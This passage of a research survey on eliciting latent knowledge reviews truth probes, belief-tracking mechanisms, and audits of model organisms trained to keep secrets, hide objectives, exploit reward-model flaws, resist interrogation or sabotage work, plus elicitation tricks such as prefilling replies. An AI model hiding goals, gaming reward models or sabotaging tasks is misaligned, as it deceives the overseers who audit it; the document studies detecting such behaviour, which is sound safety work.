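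*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) proposes that models contain some truth directions that apply generally and others only to particular subjects, which would reconcile these findings. Its probes transferred well between facts, definitions, logic, fiction and ethics. They failed on sycophantic lies, in which a model tells users what they want to hear, and on lies in settings where the usual expectation of honesty is reversed. But probes trained on all these types together did well on all of them, so a general direction did exist.

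Of these cases, sycophantic lies are the most relevant to the human simulator, since both involve fitting answers to the listener. A general direction exists, which is encouraging, but finding it took labelled examples of sycophantic lies. A vault's owner could make such examples from facts she knows, but she would have to hope that the probe also worked on facts she doesn't know. The same study found that training a model into a chat assistant moved sycophantic lying further from the other types.

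*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) explains how such failures can arise. If a probe is trained only on contexts in which the model is supposed to answer truthfully, the true answer always matches the prescribed one. The probe can learn a mixture of the two, and then give inverted readings when the model is supposed to lie. As with the quirky models, probes on the middle layers gave the true answer, and the inversion appeared in later layers. The study recommends training on both kinds of context when researchers have labelled deceptive examples, and varying which symbol the model must output for each answer.

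Researchers also disagree about whether these probes measure truth. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) suggests that they may detect the model's own belief, right or wrong, and found that this signal helps predict whether a model will take back a wrong answer. *Believe It or Not* (2025) reports that after researchers implanted false facts in models, truth probes often classified those facts as true, most clearly when the statements were answers to multiple-choice questions. Scores on chat transcripts were more moderate and are harder to interpret, because the original model also scored high there, so the probes may work less well on that format. Detecting belief would be enough for ELK, because the owner wants to know what the predictor has inferred, and no method can recover a fact that the predictor has got wrong.

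The probes may be detecting how plausible or coherent a statement is rather than whether it is true, as *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) warns. In one of the more direct comparisons of truth and human belief, the researchers also trained one probe to tell true statements from false ones, and another to tell what people in a historical era believed from what they would have rejected. The directions the two probes learned were almost perpendicular, so those models did not represent an era's beliefs as simply a weaker version of the truth.

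### One variable or two

A model may not use its directions for facts and for someone's beliefs separately, even if they are perpendicular. To test whether it does, researchers have to change what the model represents about the person's belief and check that its representation of the facts stays the same. The best-studied cases are short stories in which a character misses an event.

In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) used stories such as one in which Noor, a barista, fills a jug with oat milk and a colleague swaps the oat milk for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in only one of the story's two versions. The researchers gave Mistral-7B, a small language model, each story followed by a statement about the milk, and trained probes to predict whether the statement was true and whether Noor would believe it.

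| Version | Statement | True? | Does Noor believe it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noor sees the swap | The jug contains almond milk | yes | yes |
| Noor sees the swap | The jug contains oat milk | no | no |
| Noor misses the swap | The jug contains almond milk | yes | no |
| Noor misses the swap | The jug contains oat milk | no | yes |

The two answers match in exactly half of the rows, so a probe that read the truth instead of Noor's beliefs would score only 50% on her beliefs. Probes could read the truth from many of the model's attention heads (the components that move information between words). On Noor's beliefs, probes on most heads did no better than chance, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers exceeded 80%. Some heads carried information about both the truth and Noor's beliefs.

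Zhu and colleagues then changed the activations and asked the model what Noor believed. Pushing them towards "Noor believes this" had almost no effect, and random changes did very little. Pushing them towards "Noor believes this and it is false" raised accuracy from 33% to 66% on stories where she misses the swap. It also lowered accuracy from 95% to 85% on stories where she sees it, partly because the model gave more unusable answers.

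The model evidently uses information related to the difference between Noor's belief and the facts. But a general push towards "the character is mistaken" could produce a similar pattern, so the experiment doesn't establish that the model has a separate variable for her belief.

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traced the mechanism in more detail, mainly in Llama-3-70B. In their stories, two characters each fill a container with a drink. The model marks each character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind, and stores the markers for the character and container alongside the drink. When a question names a character and a container, the model uses their markers to find the right drink.

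The researchers tested this by copying activations between stories. In one example, the original story's answer was "coffee", its second drink, and the other story's answer was "tea", its first drink. When they copied activations from layers 34 to 52 of the other story into the original, the model answered "beer", the original story's first drink, so those activations held the drink's position rather than the drink itself. Copying from after layer 56 produced "tea". In a separate test, they copied activations from a story in which one character can see what the other does into one in which she can't. The model's answer changed from "unknown" to the drink she would have seen.

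This is much closer to reverse engineering than a probe is, because it shows which information the model uses and in what order. But Prakash and colleagues ran each experiment on 80 stories the model already answered correctly. In their main stories, a character who hasn't seen something has no belief about it, rather than a false one.

Their account also complicates the search for a belief variable. In their account, the model stores information from which it can work out a character's belief, and puts the answer together when asked. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) offers similar evidence. Its prompts give an object's real colour and a different colour that a character believes it has. The study finds that the model separates the two through how it routes information to a slot that both kinds of answer share. If the question mentions neither belief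 nor reality, the model defaults to the real colour.

An analyst who labelled such a slot "the colour of the object" would be right for only some questions. She would have to include the routing in her interpretation map.

Separate storage does occur in some networks. In *Beliefs in feedback* (2026), transformers (the type of network behind current language models) learned to predict sequences produced by interacting agents. As their predictions improved, they developed a separate linear representation of each agent's beliefs. The researchers replaced one agent's belief with one taken from another sequence and compared the network's new predictions with those a Bayesian calculation gives for the altered beliefs. From this test and others using partial replacements, they concluded that the network had learned how beliefs affect the sequence rather than memorised examples. As in ARC's setting,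 the networks were trained only to predict, but they separated two agents' beliefs from each other rather than a belief from a fact.

### What causal tests have separated so far

| Work | What it separates | Causal test |
|---|---|---|
| Farquhar and colleagues | The content of a text from a character's opinion of it | None |
| Mallen and colleagues | The correct answer from an error the model learned to give | Mostly probes |
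| Zhu and colleagues | What is true in a story from what a character believes | Pushing activations in a chosen direction |
| Prakash and colleagues | What a character has seen from what she hasn't | Copying activations, layer by layer |
| *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* | A real colour from a believed one | Interventions on one shared answer |
| *Beliefs in feedback* | One agent's beliefs from another's | Replacing one agent's belief |

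Causal evidence can distinguish a fact from a belief about it, at least in small, simple cases. The strongest tests change one thing that should affect only the belief, such as whether a character was looking. An analyst could do the same with the vault by varying whether the owner sees a theft and checking which variables change.

These cases are easier than ARC's in three ways. The researchers knew both the truth and the belief, and usually used that knowledge to find the variables. Anyone who read the stories could also work out what was true, whereas ARC is concerned with facts that the predictor has inferred and people haven't. Finally, the beliefs belonged to characters in the text, whereas a human simulator imitates the person who will read the answer. That person may not appear in the input, so the analyst may have no sentence to change about what she saw.

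*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) illustrates how hard it is to overcome the first two limits. It tests whether probes can recover a model's "default belief" while the model plays a character who holds contrary views. To establish the default belief, the researchers asked the ordinary assistant each question five times and kept only the questions it answered consistently and correctly. This is a sensible way to make sure that the model knows the answer, but it works only for questions whose answers the researchers also know.

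### An experiment that would settle it

A simulated vault like the one for comparing interpretation maps could also remove these limits, because the analysts would never see the simulator's records. This time, the footage would include an owner who calls the police if she believes the diamond is gone. Researchers would train 20 predictors on it. The owner would appear in almost every training video for some predictors, which would make her beliefs prominent, and in hardly any for others. The withheld records would show where the diamond was and what the owner believed.

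Three teams would then examine each predictor. One would train a reporter on the owner's answers, another would use a label-free probe such as CCS, and the third would reverse-engineer the network and intervene on it. The third team could use general knowledge about diamonds and people, but not the owner's answers about particular videos. Each team would have to commit to one reading of "where the diamond is" before anyone opened the records. The researchers would score the teams only on thefts the owner missed.

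Suppose the third team found a variable for the diamond and another for the owner's belief, but couldn't tell which was which. By guessing, it would choose correctly for about half of the 20 predictors, and would have only a 2% chance of being right on 15 or more. A score that high would be good evidence that the team had used its interventions to tell the variables apart.

If the label-free probe's answers followed the owner's beliefs whenever she was prominent but the third team's answers did not, the protection would come from causal evidence rather than the absence of labels. If the third team made the same mistakes as the probe, the critics would be right that human beliefs can get into the answer without human labels, even when analysts study the mechanism. The researchers should then repeat the test with an owner who watches the footage but never appears in it, and with thefts that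 use a physical effect no team has been told about.

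## Can human or automated interpreters recover knowledge that was hidden from them?

If an analyst accepts an interpretation because it matches her expectations, the interpretation will be wrong wherever her expectations are wrong. Defenders of interpretability therefore need another way to check interpretations. One is a planted-knowledge test, in which an experimenter trains a model to learn a fact but not reveal it in its answers. An interpreter who hasn't been told the fact then tries to find it, and the experimenter checks the answer. The auditing game in Hubinger's 2019 post was an early proposal for such a test. The quirky-model experiments were a partial version, because the researchers knew which property to look for.

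### A secret word

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, based their test on Taboo, a game in which players describe a word without saying it. They trained 20 copies of Gemma 2 9B, a small language model, on conversations in which the model gives hints and a user guesses. Each copy had its own secret word, which never appeared in its training data or prompt, so it had to infer the word from the hints it was learning to give. Each copy also learned not to confirm a correct guess.

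They tried two internal methods. The *logit lens* takes activations from an earlier layer and applies the network's last step, which turns activations into probabilities for the next word. This shows which words the activations already favour partway through the computation. The other method picks out the most active features in a sparse autoencoder. A method succeeded on a model if at least one of its ten attempts produced the word:

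| Method | Uses internals? | Models where it found the word |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the word | no | 0% |
| Trick questions written by another AI system | no | 17.5% |
| Writing the start of the model's reply, before any play | no | 15% |
| The same, after three turns of play | no | 70% |
| Another language model guesses from the hints | no | 95% |
| Logit lens, one guess per attempt | yes | 35% |
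| Autoencoder, one guess per attempt | yes | 35% |
| Logit lens, five guesses per attempt | yes | 75% |
| Autoencoder, five guesses per attempt | yes | 55% |

The internal methods did much better than asking the model directly, but worse than guessing from the hints. The rows with five guesses are also lenient, since they allow up to 50 candidate words per model. The researchers read the activations at layer 32 because the secret words often appeared there, which they could see only because they already knew the words. An auditor could choose a layer in the same way by practising on models whose secret words she knew, but that layer might not work on the model she cared about.

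Cywiński and colleagues put little weight on the 95% result, since a model with a hidden objective is unlikely to give helpful hints. The result is still useful for ELK because it shows that an interpreter could pass this test by reasoning about the visible conversation, without learning anything from the network.

### Secrets that the conversation doesn't reveal

A follow-up paper, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025), made that kind of reasoning less useful by adding two models to the Taboo one. The first receives an instruction in Base64, a standard way of encoding text as letters and digits. It follows the instruction, for example by replying in Polish, but never reveals it. The second gives advice suited to a user of one gender while denying that it knows the user's gender.

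The interpreters were smaller language models that saw a single exchange and the output of one method. They knew what sort of secret to look for. The interpreter for the Base64 model couldn't decode Base64, so the model had a skill that its interpreter lacked.

Some prompts were ordinary questions, and the model's answers could contain clues to the secret. Others were direct demands for the secret. When the model refused, its refusal contained no clue, so an interpreter who read only the conversation had to guess. These refusals are the closest the experiment comes to separating the direct translator from the human simulator, because even the best-informed reader of the transcript wouldn't know the answer.

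The internal methods consistently helped on the direct prompts, except with the Taboo model, where almost nothing worked. On ordinary questions, Cywiński and colleagues also extracted the same information from the original model, before it had learned the secret, as a control. This didn't help the interpreter, except slightly in the Base64 task, because the original model could already decode some Base64. The useful signal therefore came mostly from what the model had learned, not from the prompt.

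Questioning still did better. The most effective techniques write the first few words for the model, such as "My secret is:", and let it continue. They uncovered the Base64 instruction and the user's gender more than 90% of the time.

Cywiński and colleagues attribute part of the gap to the fact that a model can refuse to answer without using its secret. The secret may then be missing from the activations on that run, leaving the internal methods nothing to find. ARC's predictor is an easier target in this respect, because it has to take a theft into account to predict the footage. But it's harder to question, because a network that only predicts video has no connection between its knowledge and words, while a language model already has one and can complete "My secret is:". The success of questioning here is therefore little evidence that the vault's owner can do without interpretability.

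Planting a secret can also make the test too easy. In an earlier draft, the researchers trained the Taboo and gender models without any unrelated conversations. This biased the models' activations towards their secrets and made the internal methods unrealistically effective on the Taboo model. The researchers then added ten times as much unrelated chat as secret-related data. The original Taboo models were trained only on the game, so the 35–75% success rates for recovering their secrets may be too high for the same reason.

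### Hidden objectives

An objective is harder to identify than a word because it can show up in many unrelated behaviours. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes a game from earlier that year in which Marks and colleagues had four human teams investigate a model with a hidden objective. The model exploited flaws in reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. For instance, it would add chocolate to unsuitable recipes and conceal the reason.

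When Marks and colleagues had the model write the user's side of a conversation, 1.2% of samples revealed information about the flaws. When they had it continue a third-person description of the assistant, 11.4% did. Sheshadri and colleagues built a similar model from Llama 3.3 70B, and both techniques failed almost completely after they trained it to resist interrogation.

An autoencoder gave the researchers a better lead. One of its 20 most active features responded when the model cited a country's population for no reason, recommended films or told users to vote. It also responded to the training documents that described these flaws in reward models, even though the autoencoder had been trained on the original Llama model, without any of those documents. But the feature also responded to chemistry terms and other technical material, and the researchers already knew the objective when they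 picked it out. They didn't run a game of their own and say they are unsure whether the feature would have helped a team that didn't know the objective.

As *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* points out, people can't replay a game once they know the answer, and auditors vary in skill. Automated auditors avoid the first problem. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, used one to compare tools on a much larger set of models. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a country, with two methods of planting and two of training the model not to confess:

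14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models

The auditor was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It investigated each model 16 times with each tool and made ten predictions about the hidden behaviour at the end of each run. A run succeeded if any of the ten was right.

The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs when it could only have ordinary conversations with the model. The three best tools all prompted the model with many varied prompts written by a second language model. The agent succeeded in 58.0% of runs when the tool had the model continue raw text, 53.2% when it had the model write the user's side, and 51.6% when it wrote the start of the model's reply. The agent succeeded in about 35% of runs when it had to write its own prompts for these techniques, so the improvement came from the variety of prompts.

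The internal tools helped most on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker training against confession, raising success from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from demonstrations, and tools that helped on easy models often made the agent perform worse on harder ones. Pushing the activations in a direction associated with honesty lowered overall success to 22.3%.

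This comparison measures both what the tools can find and how well the agent uses them. Sheshadri and colleagues describe a "tool-to-agent gap", in which a tool produces good evidence but the agent does no better with it. The agent might hardly use the tool, fail to separate signal from noise, or not know which hypothesis the evidence supports. A better interpreter might therefore get more from the same internal tools.

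The scoring also hides a step that matters for ELK. If each successful run with the best tool contained one correct prediction, only

0.58 × 1/10 ≈ 6%

of the tool's predictions would be right. With a planted behaviour, a judge who knows the answer finds the right one. An auditor of a real model can test each prediction by trying to provoke the behaviour. The vault's owner can't do this with ten different answers about a theft that she has no way to see.

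People can identify sabotaging models without looking inside them when the models don't try to hide. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, gave a human auditor five models, three of which sabotaged work at Anthropic. He used an automated agent to generate and score conversations, and identified all five models correctly within two hours. The agent's own scores and summary exposed only one saboteur, because the evidence against the other two got lost among thousands of transcripts. Nobody had trained the saboteurs to conceal what they were doing, so the result is only weak evidence about whether auditors can recover hidden knowledge.

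### Training the interpreter

Nobody can inspect a large network by hand, so software will have to do much of the analyst's work. The proposal to train a reporter on the judgements of interpretability experts is a direct way to build that software. Trainers would ask the reporter about a specified part of the predictor and compare its answer with what an expert concludes after using every available tool. They would start with small parts and work up to larger ones, hoping that the reporter learns the experts' methods and can apply them where no expert has looked. They might also show it earlier versions of the same part, along with the data the predictor was about to learn from. For example, if the next batch of data is full of cats, the reporter can predict that a cat-detecting circuit will form.

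Here, human experts label what a mechanism does instead of where the diamond is, and other people can check their labels by repeating their interventions. But as with ARC's reporters, wherever the labels are wrong, a reporter trained on them scores better by imitating the experts than by answering correctly. If the experts label *w*, the variable that also responds to the optical effect, as "the diamond is present", the reporter will repeat the error. Experts can label only the parts they understand, so the reporter still has to generalise from easy cases to hard ones.

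Automatic labelling is already common. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which a person or a language model looks at the inputs that most activate a feature and writes down what they have in common. Researchers first automated this for neurons in GPT-2 and later for autoencoder features. Human expectations enter when the labeller decides what the inputs have in common. If the most active examples for *w* all show real diamonds, a sensible labeller will write "diamond". The same paper warns that a label that works well can fail when the data change.

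Other systems describe activations directly. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary English. Given activations from a Taboo model, their oracle could name the game and the secret word, "tree". Training on more varied data improved the oracles, including on tasks very different from their training tasks.

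According to *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), the standard training for activation oracles combines conversations about activations, yes-or-no classification tasks, and predicting the text before or after a stretch of activations. The prediction task needs no labels because the text itself is the answer. The other two need questions whose answers the researchers already know, often because they wrote the prompt that produced the activations. As in ARC's baseline, the oracle is trained on cases that people can answer and then used on cases that they can't.

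### Descriptions without answers

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, try to do without known answers. They train a pair of language models. The describer turns an activation *h* into a passage of English, and the reconstructor turns the passage back into an activation *ĥ*. Training minimises the average of

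‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²

A description is good if it lets the reconstructor recover the activation, whatever people think of it. Quality is measured by comparing the reconstruction's error with the error from always guessing the average activation. If the average guess has an error of 1 and the reconstruction has an error of 0.3, the pair explains 70% of the variation. The trained pairs explained 60–80%.

The formula doesn't require readable English, so human language has to come from another part of the training. Before the main training, both models practise on summaries of text written by Claude Opus 4.5, and this alone gets them to 30–40%. This starting point and a penalty during the main training keep the descriptions intelligible. The summaries describe what a reader would notice in the text, which is a reasonable place to start but also the perspective a human simulator would take.

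The formula has a further weakness. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) points out that it doesn't penalise false additions. Suppose one description says that the diamond is gone and another, otherwise identical, says that it is in the vault. If the reconstructor turns both into the same activation, then

‖*h* − *ĥ*(gone)‖² = ‖*h* − *ĥ*(in the vault)‖²

and training has no reason to prefer the true one. ARC's two reporters tie on human labels, and these two descriptions tie without any. The tie disappears if the reconstructor responds to that part of the description, but the formula doesn't guarantee that it will.

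Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their descriptions often had the right theme but the wrong details. For example, a description of a text about a dynasty might name one of its kings whom the text never mentions. Claims that recur across neighbouring words are more likely to be true. An analyst can catch an invented king by reading the text, but that won't reveal whether an inference was invented.

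The researchers therefore test descriptions by other means. For example, when Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the description suggested that it was planning to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers edited the description to refer to a mouse, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. When they added a large enough multiple of the difference, the rhyme changed about half the time. In another case, an early version of the model answered an English message in Russian. The descriptions suggested that it had decided the user's first language was Russian, so the researchers looked for a cause in the training data. They found prompts that had been translated into English but were paired with untranslated replies.

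Nobody had planted that fault, so it is better evidence than most in this field. The check was also independent of the descriptions, because the faulty data would have been there whatever anyone expected. The check still required a record that people could read once they knew where to look.

### Whose knowledge is in the description?

A system that describes a target model's activations is usually a capable language model with plenty of knowledge of its own. It might recover the original text from the activations and then answer from that knowledge. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo et al., 2025) tests how much of a describer's success depends on the activations. Privileged information here means information that an observer can get only by looking inside the target model.

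One experiment reused questions from earlier evaluations of describers, such as naming a country's currency. A trained describer that read activations from Llama 3.1 8B answered 64% correctly, and so did the same language model when given only the original text and the question. With Ministral 8B, the describer scored 61% and the text-only model scored 68%. An untrained method for describing activations did worse in both cases. Good scores on these questions therefore don't show that a describer has learned anything about the target model beyond its input.

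Li and colleagues then trained a separate model to reconstruct the input text from Llama's activations. They gave the reconstructed text, which could contain mistakes, to an ordinary language model and asked it the same questions. It averaged 64% correct across the six categories, the same as the describer. This shows that reconstructing the text is enough to match the describer's accuracy, though it doesn't prove that the describer works that way.

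In their last test, they gave the target and the describer different knowledge. When the describer had knowledge that the target lacked, it tended to make up an answer from that knowledge and present it as the target's.

This is very close to ARC's failure. A describer of the vault's predictor could recover the footage from the activations and, because the footage shows a diamond on the pedestal, report that the diamond is safe. It would have learned what people believe from its language-model training text, without any training on answers about diamonds.

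A later paper, *Building Better Activation Oracles*, acknowledges that oracles are hard to evaluate because they might be reconstructing the text. It proposes training them on better conversations and giving them activations from several layers and positions. These changes may give an oracle more information, but they don't show where its answers come from. In the Taboo game, an oracle that recovered the hints could often guess the word from them, as the other language model did.

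Fraser-Taliente and colleagues start their describer as a copy of the target, so both begin with the same knowledge. The describer therefore has less knowledge of its own to substitute for the target's, but it is also harder to tell whose knowledge an answer reflects. Their stronger evidence comes from the intentionally misaligned model that Marks and colleagues built. Automated auditors given the descriptions found the root cause of its behaviour more often than auditors with other tools. Earlier automated auditors had needed to see the data that made the model misbehave, but these could succeed without it.

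Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, built tests that come closer to what an auditor needs. The tests measure whether the descriptions can reveal latent knowledge, show that a hint misled the model, or show that the model silently made something up. Scores on every test rose early in training, but some fell with extended training. Better reconstruction is therefore not a reliable sign of more useful descriptions, as one would expect if training does not reward true details over false ones.

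The simplest remedy is the control that Cywiński and colleagues used for their secret-keeping models, which is to run the same text through a version of the model without the hidden knowledge and see whether the description changes. If it doesn't, the description came from the text or the describer. This works for planted knowledge because the earlier version still exists, but the vault's owner has no copy of her predictor that lacks only the knowledge of the theft.

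### Words the model is ready to say

A method without a describer avoids the problem of the describer's own knowledge. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026, introduces one called the Jacobian lens. It measures how a small change to the activations at one layer would, on average, change what the model says now or later. The researchers compute this average over 1,000 prompts and store it as a matrix *J*. For an activation *h*, they then calculate

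word scores = the network's last step applied to *J* × *h*

The highest-scoring words are those that the activation makes the model most likely to say in some context, even if the model never says them in this one. The logit lens skips the matrix *J*, so it assumes that every layer uses the same coordinates. The Jacobian lens corrects for changes between layers, so it can read earlier layers.

The words it finds often appear in neither the input nor the output. For instance, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 read the raw sequence of a protein, the words identified the protein's function. In a model trained to please flawed reward models, the words included "reward" and "bias", and in one trained to write malicious code, they included "secretly" and "trick". Causal interventions suggest that these representations matter for more complex reasoning. When they were suppressed, the models struggled with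 such reasoning but still wrote fluently.

This is good evidence that some labels come from neither an analyst's guess nor a describer's general knowledge, because the lens gets its words from the target network's own weights. But the researchers knew what the two misaligned models had learned, so these examples aren't blind tests. Someone who saw "reward" and "bias" in a list would still have to work out what the model was doing with them.

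The lens also covers only part of what a network represents. In its basic form, it finds only concepts that match a single item in the model's vocabulary, usually a word or part of one. Most of the model's features lie outside this set, and the model can make many automatic inferences without it. An inference about camera tampering could therefore influence a prediction without the lens detecting it. If the lens did return "diamond" and "safe", the analyst would still need interventions to tell whether the words referred to the diamond or to somebody's belief about it. A predictor that only produces video has no vocabulary for the lens to use.

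All of these methods use human words or judgements somewhere, though not always in training:

| Method | What training rewards | Where people's words or judgements come in |
|---|---|---|
| Reporter trained on experts | Matching an expert's account of a mechanism | Every training answer |
| Automatic feature labels | Rebuilding activations from features | The naming of each feature afterwards |
| Activation oracles | Answering questions and predicting nearby text | The choice of questions with known answers |
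| Natural language autoencoders | Rebuilding activations from a description | The summaries used at the start, and the reading of the result |
| Jacobian lens | Nothing, since researchers calculate it | The model's vocabulary, and the reading of the word list |

### Facts that nobody could plant

Planted-knowledge tests let researchers check interpretations against something other than the analyst's expectations. On the refusals in the secret-keeping experiment, an interpreter using internal methods recovered facts that no reader could have learned from the conversation, so a human simulator with only the conversation would have failed.

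Experimenters can plant only secrets they understand. Every secret in these tests was a fact that could be stated in a sentence, and the models learned it from text. An interpreter who finds the concept "tree" recognises it at once, but she might not recognise a variable for a physical effect that has no name, even if the tool displayed it clearly. Success in these tests is therefore evidence that she can find familiar concepts inside a model, but it leaves open whether she could find unfamiliar ones.

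When the correct answers are unknown, researchers have to rely on indirect checks. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues wanted to know whether Claude sometimes suspects that it is being tested without saying so. They couldn't observe the suspicion directly, so they checked whether their measure of it changed as expected. Descriptions mentioned testing more often on evaluation transcripts than on real conversations, and less often after the researchers made the test prompts more realistic. This is useful evidence, but a describer that recovered the text and judged for itself whether it looked artificial would produce much the same pattern.

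Experimenters could make planted tests harder by widening the gap between what the model understands and what the interpreter does. The Base64 task did this on a small scale, because the interpreter couldn't decode what the model could. Chemists could plant knowledge of a reaction in a model and give the model to interpreters who know no chemistry, then repeat the test with more advanced material. If success fell steadily as the gap widened, the tools probably wouldn't recover much knowledge beyond human understanding. If success stayed high, the critics' case would be weaker, though somebody would still have understood every planted fact. Superhuman chess programs allow a different kind of test, since people can try out a program's concept on the board even if nobody had thought of it before.

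## How much translation costs when the model's concepts are not ours

ARC's counterexamples about how much computation translation takes and about mismatched concepts suggest that an analyst may be unable to finish translating the predictor, even if they never confuse the diamond with a belief about it.

The analyst's task depends on the length of the shortest interpretation map that gives the direct translator's answers. Suppose the predictor has 10¹³ variables, so that pointing to one takes log₂(10¹³), or about 43 bits. If the diamond's location depends on 1,000 variables, listing them takes about 5 kilobytes. If it depends on ten billion, the list takes about 54 gigabytes, not counting the instructions for combining them. Suppose also that a model of how people interpret footage takes one gigabyte. Even training with a penalty on complexity would then favour the 5-kilobyte map over the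 human simulator, but it would favour the human simulator over the 54-gigabyte map. An analyst could still use the longer map, but only if she had the time and computing power to find it.

There may also be no map to human terms, because nothing in the predictor's state corresponds to the question people are asking. This threatens ELK less than it might seem, since the owner only needs to know where the diamond is, not the physics behind the theft.

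### How much of a network people can explain

Nobody has measured the length of such a map for a large network, so the evidence is indirect. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tried to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model, produced particular answers. Their method, from the companion paper *Circuit Tracing*, replaces some of a network's neurons with easier-to-interpret features that imitate them. Their replacement had 30 million features. For each prompt, they drew a graph of which features influenced which others on the way to the answer. Whatever the replacement failed to reproduce went into "error nodes", which nobody can interpret.

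The model completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph contained features for Dallas, Texas and state capitals, which suggested the model worked out the state first. When the researchers swapped the Texas features for California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". They had chosen their labels before measuring the effects of such changes, so they couldn't adjust them to fit the results.

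Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from the graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say that even in those cases, their findings capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

The rest of the model isn't necessarily alien. The researchers found features for planned rhymes in about half of the poems they examined. In the other poems, they couldn't tell whether the model had not planned its rhymes or their tool had missed the plan. But the features they could interpret aren't a fair sample of the model's concepts, because an analyst can recognise a group of features as "Texas" only if she already has the concept. Later tools, such as the natural language autoencoders of 2026, also leave part of a model's activations unexplained, and that part could contain familiar concepts, unfamiliar ones or both.

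ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of much smaller networks, with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, that perform simple tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. As in its other recent work, ARC tries to explain each network by estimating its accuracy from the weights, as efficiently as it could by running the network on random examples.

ARC's test for *full* understanding is stricter. It adds up, in bits, all the surprising facts that have to be checked for the explanation and whatever is still surprising about the network's accuracy afterwards. The total should be no more than the bits of optimisation that went into selecting the network.

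The simplest worked example has 10 parameters and receives two numbers. Its possible inputs divide into six regions, and within each region the output is a simple weighted difference of the two numbers. ARC checked the signs and sizes of the parameters (14 bits), found which weight was larger in four of the regions (4 bits), and confirmed that the weights were equal to within one part in 2¹¹ in the other two (about 22 bits). The total is

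14 + 4 + 22 = 40 bits

ARC thinks this plausibly matches the optimisation that training needed. The explanation predicts an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. Getting an estimate that good from random examples would have taken tens of thousands of runs.

ARC believes it more or less fully understands a network with 32 parameters, but not the next one it studied closely, which has 432. That network finds the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. One of its 16 neurons roughly stores the largest number seen so far, ignoring the latest. Several others store a maximum that leaves out one particular number. The researchers used this idea to build a network by hand, and it reached 99% accuracy. But they couldn't match most of the trained network's neurons to those in the handmade one, and most of the 11 neurons they hadn't explained had too many connections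 to untangle. An analyst in this position has a sensible algorithm that solves the task better than the trained network does, and could easily mistake it for the algorithm that network uses.

ARC could still say what certain neurons in this network store, because those neurons take almost no input from the unexplained ones. The vault's owner likewise needs a complete account of what feeds into the one variable for her diamond. She could then ignore most of the network, unless that variable takes thousands of weak inputs from unexplained parts.

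### Full understanding or something more modest

Interpretability researchers disagree about whether to pursue full understanding. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue that the field has little to show for more than a decade of work. They report that Google DeepMind gave the work a lower priority in March 2025 after disappointing results with sparse autoencoders, which did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' requests.

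Their main argument is about size. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation a person can hold in mind takes up less than a kilobyte, about a billion times less. They suggest that if such a short explanation existed, developers could have built a far smaller model. They add that compression loses edge cases, which are often where the danger lies.

The argument about size is convincing if the map has to summarize everything a model does. But a map that answers one question can leave out almost all of that, so it could be short without implying that the model was wastefully large. The point about edge cases is more serious for the vault, because a hidden theft is an edge case. The map has to be right about rare situations, and exceptions make it longer. If there were a million kinds of exception and each needed a kilobyte, they would add a gigabyte to the map.

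Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer to start with patterns of activity across many neurons, an approach called representation engineering, and say they have used it to make models more honest. But researchers would usually need labelled examples to find the pattern for a diamond, which brings back the original problem.

ARC draws nearly the opposite lesson from the field's record. It thinks ambitious researchers have spent too much effort on partly understanding enormous models and too little on fully understanding slightly complicated ones. It thinks explaining a few hundred parameters probably has to become easy before anyone can explain billions. It also wants an algorithm to produce the explanations, so they needn't be short enough for a person to read. It calls this approach "ambitious" and "mechanistic", but says it may not be "interpretability".

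This answers the argument about human memory, but it doesn't yet give the owner a tool. ARC says it would be a major breakthrough just to estimate the 432-parameter network's accuracy as efficiently as one can by testing it on random examples.

### When two world models must share a concept

Translation would be easier if different minds tended to arrive at the same concepts. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) see signs that they do. Babies learn a word from a handful of examples, so they must already have narrowed down what it could refer to. Researchers can also often merge parts of separately trained networks, which suggests that the networks represent things in similar ways.

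Their theorem says when translation *must* be possible. Alice and Bob each have a probabilistic model of the world, and each explains two observations, *X*₁ and *X*₂, with a hidden variable. Alice's is *A* and Bob's is *B*. The theorem assumes that:

- Alice and Bob agree on the probability of every combination of *X*₁ and *X*₂.
- Each hidden variable accounts for everything the observations have in common, so that P(*X*₁, *X*₂ | *A*) = P(*X*₁ | *A*) × P(*X*₂ | *A*), and likewise for *B*. Wentworth and Lorell call this mediation.

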